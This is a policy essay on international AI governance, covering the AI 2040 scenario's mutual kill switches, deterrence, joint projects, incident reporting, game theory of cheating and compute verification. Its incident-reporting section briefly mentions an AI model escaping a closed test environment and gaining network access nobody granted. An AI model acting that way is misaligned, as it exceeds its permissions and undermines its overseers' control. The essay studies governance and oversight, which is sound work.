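The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) is a scenario published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public, and companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can see what the others are doing.

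The two countries keep building data centres during the delay. More compute allows safer but less efficient methods, and it supports economic growth, but it also makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. The authors fear an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the scenario's authors estimate that ten times more compute makes such an explosion about five times faster. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, which gives

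2033: 5 × 5 = 25 times faster

2040: 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster

An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

The new data centres therefore have to be easy to destroy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, describes two methods in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the other country. Because someone might find a way around the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country would have to bomb the other's home territory. Each could seize the other's sites, and the departing staff would presumably destroy the chips first.

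Each side would keep a reserve of chips outside this arrangement, in proportion to what it had before the deal. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20 per cent, but the ratio of their reserves would be 80 to 8. Mutual destruction of the chips inside the arrangement would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of the US level to a tenth of it.

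### How the parties would settle a disagreement

The plan devotes much more space to destroying data centres than to what the two governments do before that point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to forbid. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a line of research that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. The critique points out that states usually sign agreements to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, and that neither government is likely to expose its economy to a rival without knowing how they will settle ordinary disputes. It also suggests that any rule acceptable to Washington would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, particularly if third countries had the deciding vote.

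One of the scenario's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would be better than the present race. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because they would be accepting a definite new danger, a rival's power to cripple their economy, to reduce a danger from AI that seems distant and uncertain.

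I think the reply is right that an agreement can be useful before every procedure is settled, but it does not address adoption.

Europe's grid operators and airspace authorities wrote their procedures for refusals and appeals over decades, without first having to give a rival the means to disable their systems.

### Whether anyone would use the switch

Forethought's article has a different worry, that governments would have the switch and not use it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, which is the purpose. Here the same fear would keep each side from punishing a cheat, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres will lose its own. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it would have reason to act only if

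share of the harm that destruction prevents × chance of the harm × size of the harm > cost of losing its own data centres

Suppose US superintelligence would do China 100 units of harm, and losing its own data centres would do it 30. If destroying the data centres would stop the United States completely, China should act once it puts the chance of the greater harm above 30 per cent. If the United States may already have copied its model weights to another site, so that destruction would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to 60 per cent. The loss from destruction also grows every year as the economy comes to depend on AI. Under the plan, that loss includes chip factories and robots, because a country that kept them could soon rebuild its data centres.

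Kokotajlo replies in the 80,000 Hours interview that using the switch is meant to have serious consequences, because otherwise governments would threaten to use it in every trade dispute. He admits that a country might proceed to superintelligence, betting that the others would not use the switch. But the others would presumably hold back only if they thought the danger was moderate, and the world would have gained several years to prepare. This assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo says his greatest concern is that regulators will misjudge it. If they are wrong, the intelligence explosion starts with far more compute than it would have had without the deal.

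Inspectors who need two days to confirm a violation would be too late to stop an intelligence explosion that takes 14 hours. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the destruction of data centres without human approval. This would solve the problem of hesitation but could turn a false alarm into an economic disaster. Joint control would also be harder with a third power. If Europe caught up and put its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European violation.

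### The danger of a first strike

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres could make a crisis more dangerous. Nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines so that they can still retaliate after an attack, which allows them to wait. Data centres in Mongolia could not survive an attack, so a government that expected to lose them within hours would be under pressure to strike its rival's sites first or to use its own while it could, for example by starting a forbidden training run.

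*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, argues for the exposed locations. Data centres far from the rival would be easier to defend, so the two sides might fight over them, or leave them intact because destroying them would cost too much. If the data centres are near the rival, the owner cannot hold them and the attacker cannot capture working chips, so both sides fall back on their reserves.

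This is a good answer to the fear that one side will seize the other's compute, but a weaker one to the fear of a false alarm. A nuclear launch shows up on radar, whereas experts may disagree about whether a training run is dangerous. The LessWrong critique adds that a country whose economy depended less on AI could gain from destroying everyone's compute, even if nobody had broken the deal. The scenario does not assume that the deal would be stable. The same author cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50 per cent chance that it would break down or seriously degrade within ten years.

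Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first, of banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly. A collapse would then be less sudden, because building data centres takes time. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Better algorithms would also reach secret projects more easily than chips would.

### A joint project of middle powers

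Countries without frontier AI could pool their resources instead of seeking leverage over the countries that lead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends this to "bridge powers", countries that have talent, data and computing capacity but cannot sustain frontier development alone. The memo, published at Oxford, puts the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. EU countries must either depend on foreign models, which the supplier can restrict or withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind.

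The argument for pooling is that countries can share the cost of training a model, which is the same whether ten million people use it or a billion. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. The memo projects that by 2028 the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion and the largest cluster of chips more than $20 billion. Five countries splitting the training run equally would each pay about $1.3 billion, and all five could use the result. The proposal also relies on attracting researchers home, since 87 of the 100 most cited come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

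The proposal leaves governance largely open. Member states would supervise appointed managers who could act quickly, and the founders would decide who may use the models and on what terms. The project could not slow down American or Chinese companies because it would have no power over them. It is meant to set an example of responsible development and give its members more influence over global rules, but it might also add another competitor to the AI race.

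The European Future AI Initiative follows a similar idea on a smaller scale. It plans for the equivalent of about 11,400 chips, while the plan in the Oxford memo relied on five European sites with more than 100,000 chips each. Most of the chips in both would be American designs, so the US government could hold back either project by restricting exports.

A strong partnership could also help its members bargain with the United States. MacAskill suggests that democratic countries form a coalition before approaching the United States about a joint project, and he lists a rival programme among the threats they could make. A credible programme would help them ask for more than the 15 per cent he gives them.

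### Shareholders or inspectors instead of a joint project

Open international shareholding would leave development to one or more companies and encourage governments, funds and private citizens everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate safety and could stop a dangerous product, but would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell. Supporters expect governments to respect established property law more reliably than they would respect a new AI institution. The proposal would also require only modest change, because private companies already lead AI development.

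Ownership does not guarantee influence, however, because companies can issue shares with different voting rights. If a company has a million ordinary shares with one vote each and 2,000 special shares with 1,000 votes each, the holders of the special shares own 0.2 per cent of the company but control two-thirds of the votes. Foreign investors would also have few remedies if the host government broke its promise. They could sue in its courts, or their governments could seize any data centres on their territory. Shareholding would still give foreigners more than a nationalised American project, which would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population. Most of the benefit, though, would go to people with money to invest.

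Inspection would let each country keep control of its own AI while others check what it does. Friedman favours starting with narrow obligations, such as notifying rivals of certain activities, giving inspectors limited access to declared civilian data centres, testing models for specific catastrophic abilities and setting up crisis hotlines. Agreements would include notice periods for withdrawal and a third party to resolve disputes. Aviation works in much the same way, with national operators, common standards and outside audits. Inspectors can report violations they detect, but they rely on others to stop them.

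A stricter variant would concentrate all frontier development at one jointly monitored site. *5 Plan A Scenarios* notes that such a site would be easy to monitor but hard to govern, because every dispute would concern the same machines and the host country would have an obvious advantage. At the other extreme, the same article describes an agreement with no shared institution, which allows each side to take strong action whenever the other seems to be moving towards superintelligence.

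### What the United States and China would have to accept

| Design | What the United States would have to accept | What China would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-founder project | Allied vetoes over major decisions; foreign kill switches | An end to independent frontier training, or exclusion from AI trade |
| AI 2040 | Public research; Chinese power to destroy its new data centres | Public research; American power to destroy its new data centres |
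| Middle-power partnership | Continued chip exports | Nothing |
| Shareholding in American companies | Foreign investors; a promise not to nationalise | Nothing, though it could keep its own projects |
| Inspection | Foreign inspectors at declared sites | Foreign inspectors at declared sites |

MacAskill expects the United States to join his project because it would keep most of the control while sharing the cost and securing its chip supply. If it hesitated, its partners could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. He concedes that many such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed superintelligence was close.

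The plan offers China much less. It leaves China out of the founding group on the assumption that Washington would refuse, and leaves out Taiwan to make later Chinese membership more likely. A country that gives up frontier training without joining would share in the reserved 10 per cent, half of which the project would divide equally among countries and half by population. If all of roughly 195 countries took part, China, with about 17 per cent of the world's people, would receive

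5% / 195 + 5% × 0.17 ≈ 0.9% of the project

It could buy more as a member, but even the whole 23 per cent on sale would not give it a veto over major decisions.

AI 2040 treats the United States and China more equally, and Friedman sees this as its main political weakness. Open research and time to catch up would attract China, but the United States would not want to concede them. China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Kokotajlo thinks China may agree once it realises that it cannot win the race. The LessWrong critique questions whether China will see itself as losing, given its strength in manufacturing and energy. The author who replied there accepted that the country behind generally has more reason to want a deal. If so, the leading country will sign only if it fears the technology itself as well as its rival.

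In the interview, Kokotajlo makes his proposal depend less on a treaty. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, for example by requiring them to use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and 20 per cent for research and training, which he guesses now take up about half. He expects Chinese progress to slow as well, because Chinese developers learn much from American ones. Such regulation would not need Beijing's consent, but the American companies that own the data centres would have strong reasons to oppose it.

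## Operating rules that AI could borrow

AI 2040 works out how the United States and China could destroy each other's data centres, but not how they would settle an ordinary disagreement. The operators of grids, airspace and Galileo have rules for these, and some of the rules would work for AI. In the table, "now" means that governments could adopt the rule with today's tools, even when dealing with a rival.

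| Rule | Taken from | AI counterpart | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate the work, but keep sovereignty and the right to take it back | Maastricht | Several countries have one laboratory train and run their models | Only among allies |
| Allow refusal on safety grounds, with reasons | The European grid | A national regulator keeps out a model that a joint body has approved | Now |
| Fix in advance which of two orders prevails | Collision-avoidance devices | An order to pause training overrides permission to continue | Now |
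| Record deviations and charge for them | The European grid | Meters compare training with a declared plan | With new technology |
| Let a collective body intervene, and one officer act first | Galileo | A council can halt a training run, and its duty officer can do so provisionally | Only among allies |
| Report incidents and investigate them independently | Aviation | Governments warn each other when a model fails dangerously | Reporting now; investigation only among allies |

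### Delegation with a right of recall

A country that delegates AI development to a joint laboratory can still make its own laws, for example on whether its police may use the model. Taking the work back is harder than in air traffic control, where each Maastricht state would still have its airspace if the agreement ended. A country that withdraws from a joint laboratory can reclaim the data centres on its own soil, but the other members keep the weights, which its money, data and research helped produce. If departing members may take a copy of the weights, every member has a reason to leave as soon as the model is finished.

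As a compromise, a departing member could receive the model that was current when it gave notice, but only a year later. The member could keep its hospitals and tax offices running on a year-old model but could hardly use it to overtake the others. The notice period would also give the remaining members time to replace the departing member's money and chips.

This arrangement depends on the host, which can read the weights while the model runs and could refuse to give a departing member a copy. That member would need a court that the host obeys. The seven countries behind the European Future AI Initiative have one because they all belong to the EU, and they could write the right to a copy into the laboratory's founding documents. The United States and China share no such court.

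### Refusal with reasons

Suppose an allied safety body approves a model for all its members, and the Dutch regulator then finds that the model explains how to make a poison when asked in Dutch, although it refuses in English. Under a rule like the grid's, the regulator could keep the model out of the Netherlands but would have to send its evidence to the other members without delay. They would probably want to test the model in their own languages too. None of this requires new technology or access to the model's weights.

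An AI version of the grid's rule should let regulators refuse to run a system but not refuse to halt one, unless a sudden stop would itself endanger people, as with a model that controls hospital equipment. If an AI regulator had a grid operator's full freedom to refuse on security grounds, it could decline to stop a dangerous training run by arguing that national security requires its country to stay ahead.

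The reasons for refusing an instruction also have to be checkable. If a line can carry 2,000 amperes, a neighbouring operator can verify that an instruction would have overloaded it. The closest AI equivalent is a published test with a pass mark. On 10 November 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries used even a few of the same tests, each could judge whether the other's reason for refusing was genuine.

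### Which order prevails

After the Überlingen collision, ICAO told pilots to obey the collision-avoidance device rather than the air traffic controller when the two conflict. Engineers at a data centre could face a similar conflict if a regulator ordered them to pause a training run and their management told them to continue. A simple rule would be that the order to pause prevails for 72 hours, until a named official decides whether the run continues.

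Pausing a training run is fairly cheap. Developers regularly save copies of a half-trained model, so they can resume from the latest one, and the main cost is idle chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a three-day pause of a large cluster costs

100,000 chips × $2 × 72 hours = $14.4 million

That is about 0.2 per cent of the $6.6 billion that the Oxford memo projects for the most expensive training run of 2028. The same rule would be dangerous to apply to some models already in use. If a model is defending a bank's network during an attack, switching it off helps the attacker. The rule should therefore cover only training, and deployed systems should have separate instructions.

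Any government can impose this rule on its own companies without a treaty. An order from abroad would need a digital signature so that staff could tell it from a forgery, but digital signatures have been in use for decades.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed on something that resembles a rule of precedence. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The pledge covers who must take part in a decision, but not what happens when the human and the machine disagree. At Überlingen, humans were involved throughout, and one crew followed a human whose information was worse than the device's. An officer whose AI system warns of incoming missiles while the radar shows nothing would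 face the same choice with more at stake. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the pledge will work in practice.

### Metering and charging

Grid operators compare each area's metered exchange with its schedule and charge for the difference. An AI agreement could do the same with the computation that goes into training:

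computation = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed used × time

Ten thousand chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days, perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

If the company had declared 8 × 10²⁴, it would pay for the other 2 × 10²⁴.

Trustworthy measurement is harder than the arithmetic. A cross-border power line has a meter at each end, but no neighbouring country records what a data centre computes. Inspectors could check a data centre's declarations against its electricity use and chipmakers' sales records, but neither shows what the chips were computing. Friedman lists what the parties to AI 2040 would still have to take on trust, including the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the standards of evidence. He notes that the project's own assessment found that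 many essential verification systems did not yet exist, and that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule.

The plan aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute. Even the remaining 1 per cent could matter. If the world had 20 million such chips, 200,000 would be outside the system, and in 90 days they could perform

200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ calculations

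This is more than half of the 10²⁷ at which MacAskill's treaty would require the project's approval.

Even with better meters, charges would not suit every breach. A grid operator can use the money to buy another megawatt-hour, but no payment undoes the creation of a dangerous model, and a rich company might treat the charge as the price of a licence. Charges would work for late declarations and small overruns, if the rules also set an upper limit that nobody could pay to exceed.

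### An officer who can act first

Galileo's emergency rules let one official give provisional orders until the governments decide. In an AI project, a council of member states could have the power to halt training, and its duty officer could order a halt within the hour.

If one member of a nine-member AI council is accused, the council could exclude that member from the vote and require five of the remaining eight votes. It should not copy Galileo's rule, which lets the accused member vote, or ICAO's, which still counts the excluded parties when calculating the majority needed.

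It also has to decide what happens when the officer's order runs out. It could make a temporary extension easier to pass than a permanent ban. For example, the officer's halt might last 14 days, a simple majority could extend it by 60 days, and a ban would need a two-thirds majority. A divided council would then have time to gather evidence but could not stop the work permanently.

But somebody must carry out the order. The EU's space agency would do so because it operates Galileo and EU law binds it. Allies could pass national laws that require their data centres to obey such orders. Beijing and Washington seem very unlikely to give a foreign officer that power over their leading companies. Each could still appoint an officer with authority over its own companies, and the other government could ask that officer for a halt at any hour. This would be worth having, but only national governments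 would have the power to intervene.

### What the United States and China agreed on incidents

Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*), so a dispute over chips did not have to delay the alerts. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, Institute for Security and Technology) reports that Xi's state visit to Washington later that week ended without a formal AI agreement. The paper argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

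The governments instead published short parallel statements, which ChinaTechNews quotes in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI", as does *Urgent* (2026), an English report by the state news agency Xinhua. The difference may not matter, but a definitions clause would have removed any doubt.

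A more serious gap is that nobody knew which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

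In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described the plan as a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that either government could use it to alert the other to an incident involving its own models. Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) had already warned that competition loomed over the shared risk. Six days after the speech, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

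### How aviation handles incidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the international rules for investigating aircraft accidents. The United States and China are both parties to the convention, so the comparison does not rely on countries that are friendlier with each other.

| | Aviation | US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What to report | Accidents and serious incidents, both defined in advance | "Serious" incidents, without a public definition |
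| Who reports to whom | The state where it happened, to the states where the aircraft is registered, operated, designed and built, and often to ICAO | One government to the other |
| How fast | With a minimum of delay; for larger aircraft, a preliminary report within 30 days | Quickly, without a public deadline |
| Who investigates | An independent authority, normally in the state where it happened; other states concerned may take part | No arrangement announced |
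| What the public learns | A final report, if possible within 12 months | No arrangement announced |

In aviation, a serious incident is one that involved a high probability of an accident, so states have to report near misses as well as crashes. Investigators aim only to prevent a repetition and leave blame and liability to others. In the United States, pilots and controllers who notice a danger can also report it confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation reported within ten days.

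Governments could begin AI incident reporting with events that engineers can recognise without arguing about theory, such as a model gaining network access that nobody gave it or an outsider copying its weights. The escape from a closed test environment that led OpenAI to pause its work in September 2026 would qualify even if it harmed nobody. Reporting is usable now because it requires only an agreed form, a deadline and a contact on each side, and the two governments have already promised the contact.

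The main weakness is that incidents can be concealed. A crashed airliner is hard to hide, but only the developer may know that a model has escaped. If each government reports only on its own models, the channel depends on honesty in the cases that are easiest to hide. Secrecy laws may hinder even an honest report. According to EconoTimes, China has proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, partly to stop them from spreading improperly. An exemption for safety warnings would be useful.

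Investigation is harder. Suppose an American model running in Singapore damages a hospital's records in Brazil. If the rules followed aviation's, Brazil would lead the inquiry, and the United States and Singapore would take part. Brazil's investigators would need a log of what the model did (the equivalent of a flight recorder) and perhaps access to the model itself. The American developer might give an ally's investigators that access under strict conditions, but it would be very unlikely to give it to China's.

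Aviation shows the limits of such cooperation between the United States and China. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing 132 people, American investigators took part because the rules give a role to the country where the aircraft was built. But the rules could not force China to publish a final report, and it had not done so by the third anniversary of the crash.

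### A breakthrough in 2031

The dispute between American and Chinese regulators in *AI 2040* can serve as a test of the six rules. The LessWrong critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes it at length. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising early results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from small amounts of data. The method could be worth a great deal of money, but safety checks then depend on studying a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could acquire dangerous abilities afterwards. Secret AI projects could also use the method. American regulators and outside risk assessors want a ban, but Chinese regulators do not. After the two presidents exchange threats, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

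With the borrowed rules, the dispute might go as follows. The periods are only illustrative.

| Day | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company publishes its results | |
| 3 | China's regulator sends the United States a formal notice | Reporting |
| 4 | At the American officer's request, the Chinese officer halts large experiments, and the United States halts its own | First action by an officer |
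| 4 | Both countries' companies must obey the halt even if they have a permit | Order of precedence |
| 5 | China exempts one system that would be dangerous to stop and explains why | Refusal with reasons |
| 10 | A technical panel starts work, while each government keeps authority over its companies | Delegation |
| 60 | The panel reports, and the halt ends or gives way to a lasting rule | |

Nothing has gone wrong, so the discovery is not an incident, and the notice on day 3 therefore requires an addition to the aviation model. Governments would also have to report research results that undermine existing safety checks.

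The halt has to apply in both countries because the research is public. If only the Chinese company stopped, its American competitors could spend two months catching up. A reciprocal halt on day 4 gives both sides much of what the presidents agree on in the scenario, without any threats.

The panel might have two members from each country and a fifth drawn by lot from a list the parties approved before any dispute arose. Without the list, a government could paralyse the panel by refusing to appoint anyone. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, although the LessWrong critique cites the organization as an example of settling disputes by procedure instead of power.

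The panel would not have to decide whether continual learning is good for humanity. Its question would be how often a model that passes the safety tests becomes dangerous while it learns on the job. Suppose the panel lets 300 copies learn in different simulated workplaces, tests them again and finds no dangerous new ability. If the true rate is *p* per copy, the chance of seeing no case in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a clean result is roughly

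*p* ≈ 3 / *n* = 3 / 300 = 1 per cent

The Chinese members could fairly say that the panel found no danger, and the Americans could just as fairly reply that the test doesn't rule out as many as 10,000 copies becoming dangerous if companies deployed a million. The panel would need three million trials to lower that limit to one in a million. Those trials would also have to resemble real workplaces, which nobody can guarantee for a system that learns from whatever it encounters.

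The procedure stalls here because the experts agree on the data but disagree about how much risk to accept, so more testing before the deadline will not resolve the dispute. The fifth member could break the tie, but the LessWrong critique doubts that either power would let a third party do that. Without a casting vote, the outcome depends on what happens automatically on day 60. China can wait out a halt that expires that day, while the United States has no reason to compromise if the halt continues until both countries agree to lift it.

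A better default would be to allow small experiments in both countries, with a fixed limit on computation and no release to customers. Neither side would get what it wanted, so both would have a reason to keep negotiating, and the experiments would produce evidence. This default needs the meters that do not yet exist. With them, penalties could rise in steps. If the limit were 10²⁴ calculations a quarter and a company used 1.3 × 10²⁴, then

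- within seven days, its government would have to explain the excess of 0.3 × 10²⁴
- in the next quarter, the company would lose twice the excess, leaving it 0.4 × 10²⁴
- after a second breach, it would have to stop all its large training runs and admit inspectors
- if its government prevented this, the other country could disable the chips at that one site
- only if the breaches continued elsewhere could it move to a general shutdown

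A government is more likely to use a small penalty than one that would wreck both economies, so companies would have more reason to take the limit seriously. The steps take months, though, and are suited to a company testing how much it can get away with. In AI 2040's figures for 2033, an intelligence explosion could take about two weeks. If a government started one, it would be over before the first quarter ended, so the agreement would have to let the other side skip steps in an emergency. The same divided experts would have to decide whether an emergency existed.

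## Conditions that AI lacks

The stepwise penalties in the 2031 example rely on both governments preferring to keep the agreement over what they could gain by breaking it. Grid operators and air traffic controllers can usually expect this of one another, because a member that breaks a common technical rule tends to suffer first. But a government that broke an AI agreement might gain a great deal, and the others might not notice for months.

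### When breaking a rule hurts the breaker

Airliners heading east normally cruise at odd thousands of feet and those heading west at even thousands. A pilot who breaks this rule gains nothing and risks a head-on collision. Political scientists call this a coordination game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking the rule whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it. The table gives one state's payoffs in the two games.

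| This state | The other state | Coordination game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the rule | Keeps the rule | 3 | 3 |
| Breaks it | Keeps it | 0 | 5 |
| Keeps it | Breaks it | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks it | Breaks it | 1 | 1 |

Arthur Stein applied this distinction to international agreements in 1982. States in a coordination game have to settle on a rule, but they then have little reason to break it. In a prisoner's dilemma, they have to watch one another and punish cheating. Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that coordination can still involve hard bargaining, since each state may prefer a different rule. Stephen Krasner's 1991 study of global communications found that power largely decided whose preference prevailed, even where nearly everyone wanted common rules, as with radio frequencies. The bargain over GPS and Galileo fits this finding fairly well, since the EU was the one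 that moved its signals.

Grid operators also face some prisoner's dilemmas, as Europe saw in 2018 when its clocks ran slow, but an operator that cheats gains little more than free electricity. An AI developer that secretly trains past a shared limit while its rivals stay within it could gain a lead over all of them.

### How patient governments would have to be

States that meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma have no selfish reason to cooperate. If they meet repeatedly, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good once the other cheats. Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a government gives to the next round compared with this one. This weight is low if the government is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round.

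A state that keeps the rule receives 3 in every round. One that cheats receives 5 once and 1 in every later round. Over all rounds, this comes to

keeping the rule: 3 / (1 − δ)

cheating: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Keeping the rule pays at least as well if

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If nobody notices the cheating for six rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ⁶ ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.89. If the others notice at once but the prize is 50 instead of 5, δ has to be at least 47/49, or about 0.96. The last column of the table shows how many rounds, on average, a government would have to expect the agreement to last if it discounted the future only because the agreement might end.

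| Prize for cheating | Rounds before the others react | Lowest δ | Rounds expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.89 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50 | 6 | 0.993 | 144 |

If a round lasts a month, the last row requires both governments to expect about 12 more years of cooperation. The prize of 50 is invented, but the table shows why slow detection and a large prize are so damaging together. Oddly, with a prize that large, the two states would do best to let one of them win and split the proceeds, 25 each. MacAskill's nine-founder project rests on a similar bargain, and in both cases the winner might refuse to share.

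The calculation still assumes that the victim can retaliate. A decisive lead, meaning one so large that the others can no longer do anything about it, would end the repeated game. The cheat would then receive 5 in every later round as well, and no amount of patience would make 3 look better. Suppose cheating produces such a lead with probability *q* and otherwise brings retaliation from the next round on. Cooperation then requires

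δ ≥ 0.5 / (1 − *q*)

At a *q* of 25 per cent, the lowest δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67. At 50 per cent it reaches 1, which no government can meet. Operators on the European grid can do nothing comparable, because an operator that takes too much power still depends on its neighbours just as much afterwards.

Fear of the technology itself, however, weakens the incentive to cheat. If racing ahead carries a probability *r* of a disaster that costs the racer 20, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *r*) − 20 × *r*, which falls below 3 once *r* exceeds 8 per cent. A government that believed the risk was above that level would not want to cheat first, even in a single round, but it would still need to know that its rival believed the same. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI treaty is possible therefore concerns how likely the leaders of two countries think a disaster is.

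### What inspectors could check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Inspectors have to confirm that a known data centre did what its owner declared, and that nobody is using undeclared chips. The paper covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and proposes six largely independent ways of checking it. Three use equipment inside or beside the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying.

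The three methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. They would probably fail together, because a small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If each method had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, a cheat would therefore probably escape all three more often than the one time in eight expected from independent failures.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table shows some of these, along with two of the human methods from RAND.

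| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to count chips, with cameras | Declared chips are still there | Now | The host must let inspectors in |
| Power meters | A site is working hard | Now, roughly | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Now | Depends on the staff |
| Timed replies from chips | A chip is within a certain distance | Soon | Somebody may extract the chip's secret key |
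| Replaying parts of a training run | The declared run really took place | After more research | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Counters inside chips | How much computing a chip has done | After more research | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Joint digital approval of each run | All parties agreed to the run | Speculative | No prototype exists |

Timed replies use the speed of light. A server at a known place sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. The chip's distance can be no more than

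distance ≤ *c* × reply time / 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sends a query, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

To replay a training run, the developer saves copies of the half-trained model along the way and records which data came next. Inspectors pick some stretches at random, repeat them and compare the results. If 5 per cent of the record is false, 60 random checks will find a false stretch with a probability of

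1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

This works only for a run that the developer has declared. The inspectors also need a computer that the developer is willing to load its model onto and that produces results the inspectors trust. Neither side's own computers meet both conditions.

Ansari's main finding is that a treaty would depend most on the least mature mechanisms. Counters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A programme begun now would finish between 2032 and 2034, but the agreement in *AI 2040* starts in 2029. Scher and Thiergart (2024) had similarly concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections could begin immediately but most other methods need years of research. They add that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, a government that lets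 foreign inspectors into its data centres needs fewer chips with built-in monitoring.

The equipment has to reveal tampering, but it does not have to be unbreakable. Ansari compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose nuclear inspectors need to be able to tell when somebody has tampered with a seal. A state's laboratory can probably open and alter a single chip, but doing this to thousands without leaving traces is much harder. The more serious danger is that a state builds a hidden flaw into every chip at the factory.

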